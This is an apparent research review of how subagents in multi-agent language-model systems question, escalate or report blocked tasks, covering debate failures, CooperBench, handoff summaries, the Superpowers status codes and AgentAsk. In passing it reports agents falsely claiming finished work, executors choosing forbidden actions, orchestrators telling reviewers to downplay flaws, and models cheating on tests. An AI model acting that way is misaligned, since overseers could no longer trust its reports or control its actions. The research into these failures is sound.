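The groups gave a wrong answer in 3,543 runs, 3,211 of which had more than one round. A model summarised each of these traces and tagged what went wrong, citing evidence. The researchers then used software and further models to merge the tags into six broad categories, each with narrower labels.

Three people annotated each of 200 failed traces, at first without seeing the labels. The narrower labels covered 93.4% of the errors they described. The automatic labels had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the narrower labels when compared with the final human labels. This check used far more traces than the five used to check MAST's judge.

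The researchers also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups. The groups differed most in persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep their original misreading after someone offers a correction or a competing interpretation.

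Part of that difference comes from the method. The model listed errors in the successful debates without knowing the outcome, but its instructions for the failed debates presupposed a failure. Also, a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition not recovered from its errors. The researchers therefore interpret only large gaps, and the gap between 8% and 60% is probably too large for the method to explain entirely.

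Under the narrower labels, agents ignored a correction or adopted it only weakly in 697 failed traces (22%), and ignored warnings or test results in 494. Only 29 traces have the label for an agent not clearly sharing information it held. Debaters see each other's answers automatically, so this low count is weak evidence about subagents, which have to decide what to send.

The label for weak oversight or poor questioning between rounds applies to 348 traces (11%). It covers a moderator or supervisor who doesn't ask the right follow-up question, doesn't direct the agents to an unresolved issue, or lets a correction get lost before the next round. Many groups had no supervisor who could ask questions, so the rate among supervised debates may be higher.

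The percentages shouldn't be applied to delegated work, because debaters all answer the same question, whereas a subagent has its own task and may know things that no other agent does. The models were also mostly small, and Pitre and colleagues note that their data do not fully cover software agents or long tasks in which agents work through files. But a debate supervisor is in much the same position as an orchestrator, because both receive conflicting reports and must decide whether to ask again.

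Once a debating group had agreed too soon, its agents were about 1.6 times as likely to ignore a later correction as agents at the same stage of other debates. An orchestrator that has already settled on the per-address limiter could also ignore a late report about many addresses.

### Coding agents that could message each other

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on real open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one feature. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and couldn't see each other's files. They could send messages at any time, and each message appeared in the partner's next prompt. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

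As a baseline, a single agent built both features. Working alone, GPT-5 succeeded on 48% of the tasks, compared with 28% in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 47% alone and 26% in pairs. Across five models, single agents succeeded 1,039 times and pairs 558 times, a drop of 46%, but the paper's abstract gives the average loss as 30%.

In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time. So neither the division of work nor the difficulty of the code can fully explain the failures.

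Removing the messaging tool did not significantly change agents' success, although they spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Many messages repeated earlier updates, made false claims about the code or left a direct question unanswered. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, because agents told each other which lines they planned to edit, but they said much less about what the code should do.

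In a task on Jinja, a library for text templates, one agent was adding an option for case-sensitive grouping that had to be off by default. It told this to its partner, which later reported a version with the option on. The two exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers, and neither noticed the contradiction.

The researchers read 50 failed traces by hand and sorted them by cause:

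| Cause | Share | What happened |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Expectation | 42% | An agent clearly said what it was doing, and its partner acted as if it had not |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | The agents did not get a plan, question or update across |

In the largest group, the agents had received the information. One agent warned its partner in capitals to wait, because adding a certain section to both copies would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merged code kept the partner's version of that part, which was wrong, and the tests failed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes this as disregarding the warning. But the partner may have thought that a complete copy would prevent the conflict, as an agent in the Jinja task did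 when it added its partner's code. Even so, the partner didn't check what the first agent's part should contain.

Broken commitments are harder for the receiver to catch. In another task, an agent promised to add two parameters and later reported, with a check mark, that it had added both, but one was missing. Its partner couldn't check the claim because it had a separate copy of the code.

Pairs that avoided merge conflicts sent 2.04 plans for every question, while pairs with conflicts sent 1.31. Khatua and colleagues conclude that questions are a sign of poor coordination and don't fix it. The figures don't establish that, because agents whose features overlap more are more likely to conflict and also have more to ask about. They are also weak evidence about questions that get a good answer, since many here got none.

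### Should the receiver simply trust its subagents more?

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training has made models wary of claims they can't verify, so they don't plan around a partner's changes that they can't see. Shekkizhar and colleagues found little sign of such wariness in their traces, where no agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to check a peer's factual claim. Both accounts could be right if agents accept a claim when they read it but then leave it out of their plans.

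An orchestrator that deferred more to its subagents would probably accept more of their false completion reports as well as more of their warnings. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers who agreed on a wrong answer misled initially correct models more effectively than peers who agreed on the right answer corrected initially wrong ones. Labelling a source as an authority made models more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), some receiving agents cited the correct evidence in their reasoning but still adopted another agent's wrong conclusion.

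### How a summary weakens a warning

A warning often passes through a summary before it reaches the agent that has to act on it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects blockers. In each task, a reviewing agent had correctly identified a blocker, such as a missing security approval. A model then wrote a handoff, and an executor chose what to do after seeing the handoff but not the underlying policy. In the main example, the handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality to complete later. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

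When the handoff carried the original blocker unchanged, the executor never chose a forbidden action. The results were different when a model rewrote it:

| Handoff | Blocker weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Original blocker passed on | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal handoff | 100% | 54.2% |
| Responsibility deferred to someone else | 76.7% | 60.8% |

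These rates are not estimates for ordinary work, because the tasks were synthetic, some of the handoffs came from situations that favoured going ahead, and the executor's rules did not count a caveat alone as a reason to stop. But the repairs show that the label that said to stop mattered much more than the statement of what was missing. Executors chose the forbidden action 81.2% of the time without any repair, 73.4% when only the statement was restored, and 0% when only the label was restored.

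In the limiter example, the subagent might report, "Blocked. I can't reach the database, so the sign-in page is still unprotected." An orchestrator could condense this to "database access for per-account counts is pending". The summary is accurate, but a reader could easily think the job is finished except for a minor detail.

Capable models are good at preserving the facts themselves. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), recall stayed at 0.973 or higher when a strong model passed information through six handoffs. In most message formats, the small loss occurred mainly when the model first wrote the information down. However, a recall test can't detect the problem that Sun, Wang and colleagues describe, because the text still mentions the missing approval.

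Expressions of doubt are more easily lost. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) followed information through 100 retellings by models. Places, organisations and central figures tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and qualifications disappeared quickly. Asking the model to write the last version for a human reader did not restore them. Few real systems pass a report on so many times, but a subagent's declared assumption is this kind of qualification. "I chose the per-address limiter, but the brief may have meant the other one" can easily become "the page uses the per-address limiter".

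### Messages that arrive after the decision

In Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiments, lead agents routinely submitted the final result before getting replies from the peers they had contacted. This happened more often in larger teams, where messages set off further exchanges between peers or requests timed out. The lead could not reliably distinguish a peer that was still working from one that was stuck. Other leads kept asking for information after a peer had said it was unavailable, and some teams got stuck in these loops and never submitted anything.

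Timing also mattered in *CooperBench*, where neither agent waited for the other. Pairs had merge conflicts in 29.4% of tasks when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51.5% when neither did. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because agents that plan early may also be better organised in other ways. Still, an agent can more easily follow a plan it receives before writing any code than act on a warning that means undoing finished work.

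An orchestrator faces the same choice if the subagent reading the server logs is late to report that the requests come from many addresses. If the per-address limiter is already in place and has passed its tests, the orchestrator has to reopen a task it has recorded as done.

### An orchestrator that reads only the status

An orchestrator can also miss a warning because it checks only whether the task has finished. The idle notice in Claude Code and the completed "wait" in OpenAI's system both make this mistake easy.

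A short status can contradict the report that comes with it. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' security scenarios, agents had to record which computer to isolate after an attack. Some named the right computer in their written account but entered a decoy in the field for the containment decision. Software that read only that field would have isolated the wrong computer.

Agents can also waste effort pressing each other for status updates. In a follow-up report from CooperBench (2026), a lead agent and a second agent, both running GPT-5.5, shared a task list. Under one set of team rules, the lead spent turns getting its partner to mark items as done. Without those rules, the team finished slightly sooner and succeeded on 62% of tasks, compared with 61% under them. The lead evidently had little need for the marks when combining the code.

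No one knows how often orchestrators act on the status alone. A trace shows that a report entered the orchestrator's context window, but not how much weight the model gave to each sentence.

### Do more agents or a hierarchy help?

Adding agents to a debate did not significantly reduce failures, and it made a correct minority easier to override. Groups of three lost an initially correct minority answer in 11.4% of debates, and groups of seven did so in 17.7%. Giving agents retrieved documents helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

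Khatua and colleagues also tried larger coding teams on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some of that fall was inevitable, because more features had to work at once. If each feature had succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, teams of three and four would have succeeded on about 57% and 47% of tasks. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also got worse.

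The evidence on hierarchy is mixed. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, a supervisor reduced switching back and forth between answers but not the overall failure rate. The follow-up report from CooperBench is more favourable:

| Arrangement, all with GPT-5.5 | Tasks passed |
| :- | :- |
| One agent | 56% (362 of 652) |
| Two equal agents with shared version control | 51% (329 of 645) |
| A lead and a second agent, with a shared task list and notes | 61% (390 of 636) |

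The lead helped by combining both features into one working version, a job that neither of two equal agents had. But much of the gain depended on the shared records. In a smaller test, the full team passed 31 of 50 tasks. With the lead still in charge, the team passed 15 of 46 without shared notes and 20 of 48 without a task list. A single agent passed 27 of 50 in a test of the same size, so a team with a lead but no shared notes appears to do worse than one agent working alone. The report also calls the lead a single point of failure. In 87% of the team's failures, the combined code was too broken for the tests to run.

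A fixed lead may not be necessary either. In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents proposed rules for working together, and the software then enforced them. On 47 *CooperBench* tasks, two agents under this system passed 28, and a single agent using the same model passed 26. The difference is too small to show that the pair was better, but the pair did not show the usual loss from working together. In a separate test with new team members, the average score was 25.4% without inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as text and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of *CooperBench*'s 652 tasks as broken, so success rates on the full benchmark are probably too low for both single agents and teams.

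CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tried replacing a message with a test. The agents worked one after another, and each left a small test of its feature that the next agent had to keep passing. On 14 tasks where the second agent often broke the first one's work, the number of tasks passed rose from 5 to 8. All three gains came from tasks where the first agent's feature now kept working. On each of two other sets of tasks, the team passed one task fewer with this requirement.

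## How do reporting protocols let a subagent question or return a task?

A reporting protocol is a set of rules about what a subagent can send back instead of a finished result, and what the orchestrator should do with that message. Many protocols are only text that a developer writes into the subagent's brief and the orchestrator's instructions, and the developer relies on both models to follow it. Others are built into the software that connects the agents, which can hold a task open until somebody answers a question.

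### Refusals and questions before language models

Programmers needed such rules long before agents ran on language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, published a standard library of message types so that agents from different developers could work together (FIPA, 2002). Three of these messages tell an agent that there is a problem with its request.

| Message | When an agent sends it | What the receiver can conclude | FIPA's example |
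| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| refuse | It can't meet every condition for the action, for instance because it lacks information or permission | The action is not done, and the sender considers it impossible | An agent won't book a flight because the account holds too little money |
| failure | It tried and did not succeed | The action is not done, although it was possible when the agent tried | An agent can't open a file because no such file exists |
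| not-understood | It could not make sense of a message | Nothing has happened as a result of the message | An agent doesn't recognise the vocabulary of a query |

FIPA makes only the "not-understood" message compulsory. A refusal or failure message has a slot for the reason, but an agent can leave it practically empty, and FIPA does not guarantee that the receiver will understand the reason.

A subagent that can't reach the per-account counts could send a refusal. Under FIPA's formal definitions, an agent that sends "refuse" or "failure" also declares that it does not intend to carry out the action, so the task ends unless somebody makes a new request. Protocols for language models more often have the orchestrator repair a blocked task and send it back.

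A subagent given the limiter brief could use FIPA's "query-ref" message, which asks what a description refers to, such as "the current Prime Minister of the United Kingdom" or, here, "the existing limiter". The brief would not trigger a "not-understood" message, because every word in it is clear. An agent sends "query-ref" only if it doesn't know the answer and believes that the other agent does. A subagent that assumes the orchestrator knows nothing beyond the brief would fail the second condition, and Cemri and colleagues blame this kind of misjudgement for many failures. FIPA could make belief a condition because it defined its messages in a formal logic of what agents believe and intend. A language model has no explicit list of beliefs to check before it decides whether to ask.

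*ChatDev* (2023) describes an early routine in which language-model agents request details before they answer. The paper calls this "communicative dehallucination" and presents it as a response to agents that wrote incomplete, inaccurate or unusable code. Questions are a normal part of the conversation, so an agent doesn't have to interrupt its work to ask one. But the routine gives an agent no specific way to return a task it can't do.

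### How Superpowers invites questions

Superpowers is a set of written instructions, called skills, for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Jesse Vincent and others at the company Prime Radiant develop it, and its GitHub page, *Superpowers*, had about 271,000 stars (user bookmarks) in August 2026. Under these instructions, the main agent interviews the user, writes a plan and then acts as the orchestrator. It gives each task to a new subagent, the implementer, and has another subagent review the result.

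Vincent added the protocol in stages. According to Superpowers' release notes (2026), in December 2025 subagents gained permission to ask questions before and during their work, and in March 2026 they gained the four status codes. The March release also added an instruction for the orchestrator to use the cheapest model that could handle each task. In *Superpowers 5* (2026), his post about that release, Vincent mentions this instruction together with subagents' improved ability to communicate when a task is too hard for them. The two changes are probably related, since a cheaper model is likely to need help more often.

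The details below come from Vincent's *subagent-driven-development skill (obra/superpowers)* as of September 2026. An October release moved the orchestrator's instructions for handling reports into a separate file, so their wording may have changed. The four codes still appeared in late November in the *subagent-driven-development* entry on skills.sh, a public directory of skills.

The implementer's prompt invites questions twice. Before starting, the subagent should ask about requirements, approach, dependencies, assumptions, and anything else unclear. During the work, it should ask about anything unexpected instead of guessing. The second invitation matters more for the two limiters, because the subagent learns that there are two only after opening the code.

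Vincent also assures the subagent that it can always stop and declare a task too hard, and adds: "You will not be penalized for escalating." Nothing in the workflow would have penalised it anyway. The sentence makes more sense as a counterweight to training, if training has indeed taught models that only finished work counts. The prompt then lists five situations in which the subagent should stop and escalate:

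- The task requires an architectural decision with several valid answers.
- The subagent needs to understand code beyond what it received, and can't find clarity.
- It feels uncertain whether its approach is correct.
- The task involves restructuring existing code in a way the plan did not anticipate.
- It has read file after file without making progress.

The last of these is the easiest to apply, because a subagent's context window shows how many files it has read. The third depends on the model recognising its own uncertainty, but the GPT models in *HiL-Bench* failed mostly because they were confident about something false. A subagent that opens one limiter, judges it suitable and starts work would not conclude that any of the five applied to it.

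### The four status codes

When the subagent stops, whether or not it has finished, it writes a full report to a file and returns a message of under 15 lines that starts with one of four status codes.

| Status code | When the subagent uses it | What the orchestrator does |
| :- | :- | :- |
| DONE | The work is complete | Sends the changes to a reviewer |
| DONE_WITH_CONCERNS | The work is complete, but the subagent has doubts | Reads the concerns, settles any about correctness or scope before the review, and notes the rest |
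| NEEDS_CONTEXT | The subagent lacks information that nobody gave it | Supplies the information and assigns the task again |
| BLOCKED | The subagent can't complete the task | Looks for the cause, then provides more context, a more capable model, smaller tasks or a corrected plan |

A subagent can leave a problem out of a free-form report without writing anything untrue, but a status code forces it to choose how to classify the result. If the database refused the connection and the subagent could not do the job as specified, "DONE" is false, and "DONE_WITH_CONCERNS" at least prompts the orchestrator to look for the concern. This only helps if the subagent chooses honestly. The coding agents in Ozer and Nti's experiment also had an obvious place to mention a contradiction, and most of those that noticed it did not mention it.

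The categories overlap. Vincent tells a subagent to stop if it is unsure of its approach, but also gives it a code for completed work whose correctness it doubts. A subagent that sees two limiters could follow either instruction. If it stops, it gets an answer before writing any code, whereas if it finishes first, the orchestrator may have to throw the work away. The overlap between NEEDS_CONTEXT and BLOCKED matters less, because when a task is blocked, the orchestrator first checks whether more context would solve it.

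The details of a successful task go in the file to keep them out of the orchestrator's context window, but the specifics of a blocked task must be in the message itself, so that the orchestrator receives them even if it doesn't open the file. Another rule forbids the orchestrator to ignore an escalation or to make the same model try again with nothing changed. In the AG2 trace about ribbon for gift bows, the managing agent did this three times.

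Between them, the parts of this protocol address all five steps from noticing a problem to acting on it:

| Step | What Superpowers adds |
| :- | :- |
| Noticing the problem | Five situations to watch for |
| Deciding to raise it | Invitations to ask, and the assurance about penalties |
| Having a way to send it | Two codes that make an unfinished task an acceptable result |
| The orchestrator reading it | A code at the top, and the specifics in the message |
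| The orchestrator acting on it | A prescribed response to each code |

Support for the first step is the weakest, because a list of situations can't point to the particular gap in a particular brief.

### The two limiters under Superpowers

Suppose the brief again includes the words "use the existing limiter", and the subagent has opened both files.

If the subagent returns NEEDS_CONTEXT and asks which limiter to use, the protocol works as intended. The orchestrator still has the user's remark about many network addresses in its context window, so it can answer "the per-account one" and assign the task again, with only one short run lost.

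If the subagent installs the per-address limiter and returns DONE_WITH_CONCERNS, what the orchestrator does next depends on how the subagent words the concern. "I was not sure which limiter you meant" is a doubt about correctness, which the orchestrator has to settle before the review. "The code also contains a per-account limiter" sounds more like an observation. The orchestrator may note an observation, such as Vincent's example that a file is getting large, and carry on.

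Reporting DONE is the worst case. The reviewer receives the same brief, the subagent's report, the changed code and any project-wide rules. Unless one of those mentions the many addresses, the reviewer has no reason to object, because the brief asked for an existing limiter and the code uses one.

The protocol has a gap in how it handles BLOCKED. The subagent knows that it needs the per-account limiter but can't reach the database. More context, a stronger model or a smaller task would not open the connection, and the plan is not wrong. This case needs a human, and in the March release the orchestrator's possible responses included escalating to one, but by September that option was no longer on the list. The orchestrator has to work out that a missing permission falls under another part of its instructions, which names the few situations in which it may still stop for a person.

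### When the orchestrator decides for the user

Vincent limited these stops in August 2026. According to Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026), he did so because one session that a user shared with the project had stalled for almost nine hours over a question the orchestrator could have decided.

Since then, the orchestrator has had instructions not to wait for a person while a plan is running. It settles conflicts and ambiguities itself. The specification, which describes what the user wants, takes priority over the plan, and the orchestrator uses its own judgement where neither gives an answer. For each decision, it records what it decided, why, and what the decision will cost if it is wrong. It stops and asks only in four situations:

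- an irreversible or destructive operation
- a security-sensitive action
- an effect outside its own copy of the code for which people normally ask permission, such as publishing
- a plan so broken that every way forward is a guess

Access to a database of sign-in attempts is arguably security-sensitive, so the orchestrator should stop for the blocked subagent. The choice of limiter is less clear. If the user had never mentioned the many addresses, the orchestrator would have no more information than the subagent. It could treat the choice as security-sensitive, because the limiter affects how well the sign-in page resists an attack, or as an ordinary ambiguity that it should resolve.

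If the orchestrator takes the second view, it makes the guess instead of the subagent, but declares it as an assumption. Vincent writes that "a ruling that dies with the workspace was a decision made in secret," so the orchestrator must give the user a complete list of its rulings at the end of the job.

Vincent argues that the user can see and undo a wrong ruling, while a session that waits for an answer can waste the user's whole day. This argument is persuasive for unreleased code. It is weaker if later tasks build on the wrong ruling, or if the list is so long that the user skims it. Telling subagents never to guess while telling the orchestrator to keep going also seems somewhat inconsistent, although the orchestrator usually knows more and has to leave a record.

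Tessl's *subagent driven development*, which is derived from Superpowers, uses an older rule that Superpowers also followed in June. Before the first task, the orchestrator searches the plan for contradictions and presents them to the user as one batch of questions, each next to the relevant part of the plan. The user is more likely to be at the keyboard at the start than three hours later, and one interruption is easier to tolerate than ten. But the batch can't include problems that appear only when a subagent opens the code. A designer could combine the two rules by having the orchestrator ask before the work starts and decide for itself after that.

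In October, Superpowers gained another way to ask questions early. After the main agent has written a design, a new subagent reads it as if it had to implement it, and lists the questions it would still need to ask. The main agent answers what it can and makes the minor decisions itself, marking them as its own. It takes the remaining questions to the user in one round. A new subagent suits this job because, like the implementer, it lacks the background from the conversation. It would probably notice a missing file format, but it would also have to search the code to find the second limiter.

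### Stop rules, open items and suggested answers

Other designs change when a subagent stops or what it sends back. Tan's *gstack*, another collection of skills for coding agents, uses the same four codes and nearly the same assurance that stopping is acceptable. It also requires an agent to stop after three failed attempts, when it is uncertain about security, or when the work goes beyond what it can verify.

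A subagent needs much less judgement to count its attempts than to recognize that it is uncertain. The rule would have stopped the phone agent in AppWorld, whose logins kept failing. It would not help with the limiters, because the per-address limiter works the first time and its tests pass.

A subagent can also return most of a task and leave the rest open. Reviewers in Superpowers sometimes can't check a requirement because it concerns code outside the changes they were given. They list these items separately and finish the rest of the review, and the orchestrator has to resolve each item before it closes the task. Since September 2026, reviewers have also listed anything they declined to judge. An implementer could likewise finish everything on the sign-in page that doesn't depend on the choice of limiter, then return that work with its question. This is only worthwhile if much of the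 task doesn't depend on the answer.

The form of the question also matters. In one of Superpowers' tests, a specification assigned the keyboard shortcut Ctrl+K to two different features. In all eight runs with version 7.0.1, the main agent found the conflict but only asked the user which one to choose. In all eight runs with version 7.0.2, it laid out the options and recommended one. This test involved a main agent and a user, but a subagent could write to its orchestrator in the same way: "There are two limiters, one per address and one per account. I suggest the per-address one because it is simpler."

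Such a question is quick to answer and shows what the subagent has understood, but it also makes a careless answer easier. An orchestrator that replies "yes, go ahead" without thinking back to the user's remark has approved a mistake. The subagent could lower that risk by adding what would change its plan, for example "unless the attack comes from many addresses".

### Channels that are open during the work

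Status codes are useful partly because they need no special channel. In the simplest kind of subagent that Willison describes, the parent pauses while the subagent runs. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, has a foreground mode that works this way, although the user can still approve or refuse individual tool calls.

This call is synchronous, so the orchestrator is not running while the subagent works and can't answer questions. To pause and clarify something, as Vincent invites it to, the subagent has to end its run with the question.

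Superpowers supports about a dozen coding tools with different features, so it can't rely on features that only some of them have. After a review, the orchestrator sends corrections to the original subagent, which still remembers the task, for up to three rounds. If the tool doesn't allow that, a replacement receives the brief, the open findings and the first subagent's report file, which serves as its memory. After three unsuccessful rounds, a replacement on a more capable model takes over even if the original subagent is still available, because a subagent that is still failing by then usually can't see its own mistake.

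In Anthropic's early research system, a subagent's question could wait for the slowest of the other subagents to finish. Superpowers also avoids this delay, because it never runs two implementers at once, mainly to prevent conflicting changes. The orchestrator can therefore attend to an implementer's question immediately, but independent tasks take longer.

In an asynchronous design, such as Devin's background mode, the orchestrator keeps running while its subagents work. If the agents can also exchange messages, a subagent can ask about the limiters without losing what it has read, and perhaps write tests while it waits. But the orchestrator has to notice the message. Vincent tells it to wait five to ten minutes at a time when it has nothing else to do, then list its subagents and follow up with any that have finished without reporting. This would catch cases in Claude Code's team mode where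 a subagent finishes and its final message reaches nobody.

#### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic documents three arrangements for Claude Code: subagents within one session, separate sessions that message each other, and teams of sessions that Claude starts and supervises. An ordinary subagent with the messaging tool can ask its orchestrator questions while it works, but it can't ask the user questions unless it is a fork.

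That restriction affects Superpowers. Since September, its users have been able to run the orchestrator as a subagent on a cheaper model, which roughly halved cost and time in the project's measurements. An orchestrator run this way probably can't ask the user anything directly. In any of the four situations that require a person, it has to return the question to the main session, which adds another summary that can weaken a warning.

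Anthropic's documentation also shows that a reporting rule may not reach every subagent. A developer might write "report every blocker" in CLAUDE.md, the file of project rules that most subagents load. The built-in subagents for exploring code and for planning skip that file to stay fast and inexpensive. They are also the two that nobody can resume with an answer. When Claude Code runs without a user present, the developer can instead use a setting that appends text to the standing instructions of every subagent except forks. The orchestrator then doesn't have to copy the rule into each brief.

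A subagent built with OpenAI's multi-agent service can also send its orchestrator a question, but the message does not wake the orchestrator. The approval errors in Codex are better suited to problems like a locked database than to an ambiguous brief.

#### A2A and MCP

Two open standards let an agent pause a task to ask a question. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 for agents that different companies build and run. A2A records a state for each task. An agent that needs more information sets the state to "input-required" and sends its question. The other agent replies under the same task number, and the work continues. A separate state, "auth-required", is for missing credentials. Once an agent rejects or fails a task, the task is closed, much as under FIPA's rules.

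The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools and data. In June 2025 it gained a feature called elicitation, which lets the program behind a tool ask the user for missing information during an operation. The user sees a short form and can fill it in, decline or cancel. The first version prohibited tools from using it to request passwords and other sensitive information.

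With elicitation, the question comes from the tool, not the subagent. A database tool could request a choice between two databases because its programmer foresaw that choice, but it couldn't request clarification about which limiter the user meant because it has no information about the brief.

| Channel | Who can answer | What happens during the wait |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Final message with a status code | The orchestrator | The subagent's run has ended, and the orchestrator resumes or replaces it |
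| Message during the work | The orchestrator or another agent | The subagent waits or does something else |
| A2A's "input-required" state | The agent that requested the task | The task stays open |
| MCP elicitation | The user | The tool's operation stays open |

All four channels address the third step by giving the subagent a way to send its question. A2A also makes the fourth step easier, because software can list every task that is waiting for input without interpreting any text. None of the channels helps a subagent notice that it has a question or ensures that it gets a good answer. An orchestrator can reply to an "input-required" task with the same stock phrase that the AG2 agent used.

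### Do agents follow the protocol?

A protocol written as text works only while the models have the text and act on it. Superpowers has had several failures in which models lacked the text or did not act on it.

In March 2026, agents were skipping a review step in another of the project's skills. The instructions described the step, but the checklist and flowchart omitted it, and according to Superpowers, agents follow those more reliably than prose. The September flowchart for subagents has a branch for an implementer that asks questions, but none for one that returns BLOCKED or NEEDS_CONTEXT. Only the prose covered those responses. It is unknown whether orchestrators skipped them as a result, but the earlier problem with the review step is a reason to check.

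Instructions can also drop out of the context window. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code condenses it and then reloads only the first 20,000 characters of each skill. In one session described in Releasebot's notes, the orchestrator lost the rule that limits corrections to five rounds and went through 18 on a single task. Vincent responded in October by moving the details, including those for handling reports, into files that the orchestrator reads when it reaches the relevant step, so it only has to keep in context that the files exist.

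Sometimes the reporting mechanism itself blocks a subagent. Superpowers at first kept its report files in the folder where Git stores its data. Claude Code protects that folder, so it prevented subagents from writing their reports and stopped them mid-run. Vincent moved the files in June.

An orchestrator can also discourage a subagent from reporting a problem. In some real runs, orchestrators told reviewers to skip a particular finding or rate it as minor at most, and the flaw ended up in the finished code. Vincent now forbids this, and suspects that orchestrators usually do it to avoid another round of corrections. The reviewer's trace alone would show only that it followed its instructions.

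Few of these protocols have had a controlled test. *Superpowers 6* (2026), a post on Vincent's blog Massively Parallel Procrastination, advertises builds of the same quality that are up to 50% faster and up to 60% cheaper. Those figures compare whole versions of the workflow, so they don't isolate the effect of any one rule. The release notes report no comparison of subagents with and without the status codes or the assurance about penalties.

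The closest controlled evidence comes from *ImpossibleBench*, where models could request human help with a fixed phrase that worked somewhat like BLOCKED. This option reduced cheating, though much more in some models than in others. But the models had one code instead of four, and no orchestrator had to respond to it.

Single rules would not be hard to test, because the project already tests other wording this way. When Vincent's team cut a passage that argued for writing tests before code, agents under pressure to skip that order wrote the tests first in 5 of 10 runs, compared with 8 of 10 with the passage included. Although the samples were small, the team restored the arguments in another form. Testing the sentence about penalties the same way would require only tasks with a planted blocker and two versions of the prompt.

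## Does asking improve results, and when is it worth the cost?

Asking improves results when something important is missing and the answer arrives early enough. Most of the evidence comes from single agents. The closest test of questions between agents used AgentAsk, a module that Lin and colleagues added to existing multi-agent systems without changing how those systems divide the work.

### How AgentAsk decides

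AgentAsk is a separate small model that checks each message before the receiving agent gets it. Its input is the message, the sender, the receiver, the user's request or the current subgoal, and some recent history. It decides whether to ask a question and, if so, which agent to ask and how to word it. If it decides not to ask, the message goes through unchanged.

In one example, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent took this to mean a quarter of the whole book and was about to pass on an answer of 50 unread pages. AgentAsk asked whether the quarter referred to the remainder, and the agent corrected its answer to 60.

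AgentAsk takes over the first two of the five steps, noticing a problem and deciding to raise it. But it can detect only problems that show up in the messages. It would probably miss the ambiguity in the brief "use the existing limiter", because it doesn't read the code and the brief doesn't mention a second limiter. It would be more likely to catch the problem in the subagent's report, if the report named both limiters.

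### How the module learns when to ask

Lin and colleagues state the goal as a constrained objective:

maximise E[U(τ)], subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B

Here τ is one run, including every message and every decision AgentAsk makes about each message. U measures how well the task turns out, C is the amount of tokens and time the questions use, B is the limit on that amount, and E means the average over many runs. AgentAsk should therefore ask the questions that help most within that limit.

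Training has two stages. In the first, a stronger model reads messages from logged runs and labels each one with an error type or "none". If it sees an error, it also chooses an agent to question and writes the question. The small model learns to reproduce these labels by reducing this quantity:

total loss = decision loss + λ × question loss

The decision loss measures how badly the module predicts the error type or "none". The question loss measures its errors in choosing the agent and wording the question, only on messages the stronger model asked about. λ sets the balance between the two losses.

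Imitation can't teach the module which questions are worth asking, because the labels don't show what happened afterwards. The second stage therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which the module tries different decisions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

| Part of the reward | Value | Purpose |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Usefulness | +1 if the module asks and the message needs no further question; −1 if it does need one; 0 if the module does not ask | Questions that settle the problem at once |
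| Sparing use | −s × max(n − 1, 0), where n is the number of questions in a recent window and s is the size of the penalty | No strings of repeated questions |
| Format | A small bonus for output in the required form | Short, readable questions |
| Final result | R, which is a fixed weight times the score for the finished task | Better answers from the whole system |

The reward for one message is α × usefulness + sparing use + format, where α sets the weight of usefulness. When the task ends, every decision also gets credit or blame equal to w × (R − b). Here b is a baseline score that doesn't depend on the decision, and w is a weight that increases during training, so the module learns first from individual messages and later from whole tasks.

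A module that stays silent gets zero for usefulness, so only the final result can penalise a missed question. But training on the final result alone worked poorly. On the programming benchmark MBPP, one system scored 79.04% without AgentAsk, 79.66% with a module trained only on final results, and 83.55% with the fully trained module. On a set of maths problems, the module trained only on final results raised costs by 82% and accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Rewarding only finished work may have made subagents silent, but it didn't have that effect on this module.

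### What AgentAsk gained and what it cost

Lin and colleagues tested AgentAsk in four multi-agent frameworks. The working agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and AgentAsk ran on Qwen-3-4B, a much smaller model than most clarifiers would use. For comparison, they also tested GPT-5 as the clarifier. The table shows gains in percentage points over the same framework without a clarifier.

| Framework | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (harder maths) | HumanEval (code) | MMLU (knowledge) | MBPP (code) | AgentAsk, average | GPT-5, average |
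| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
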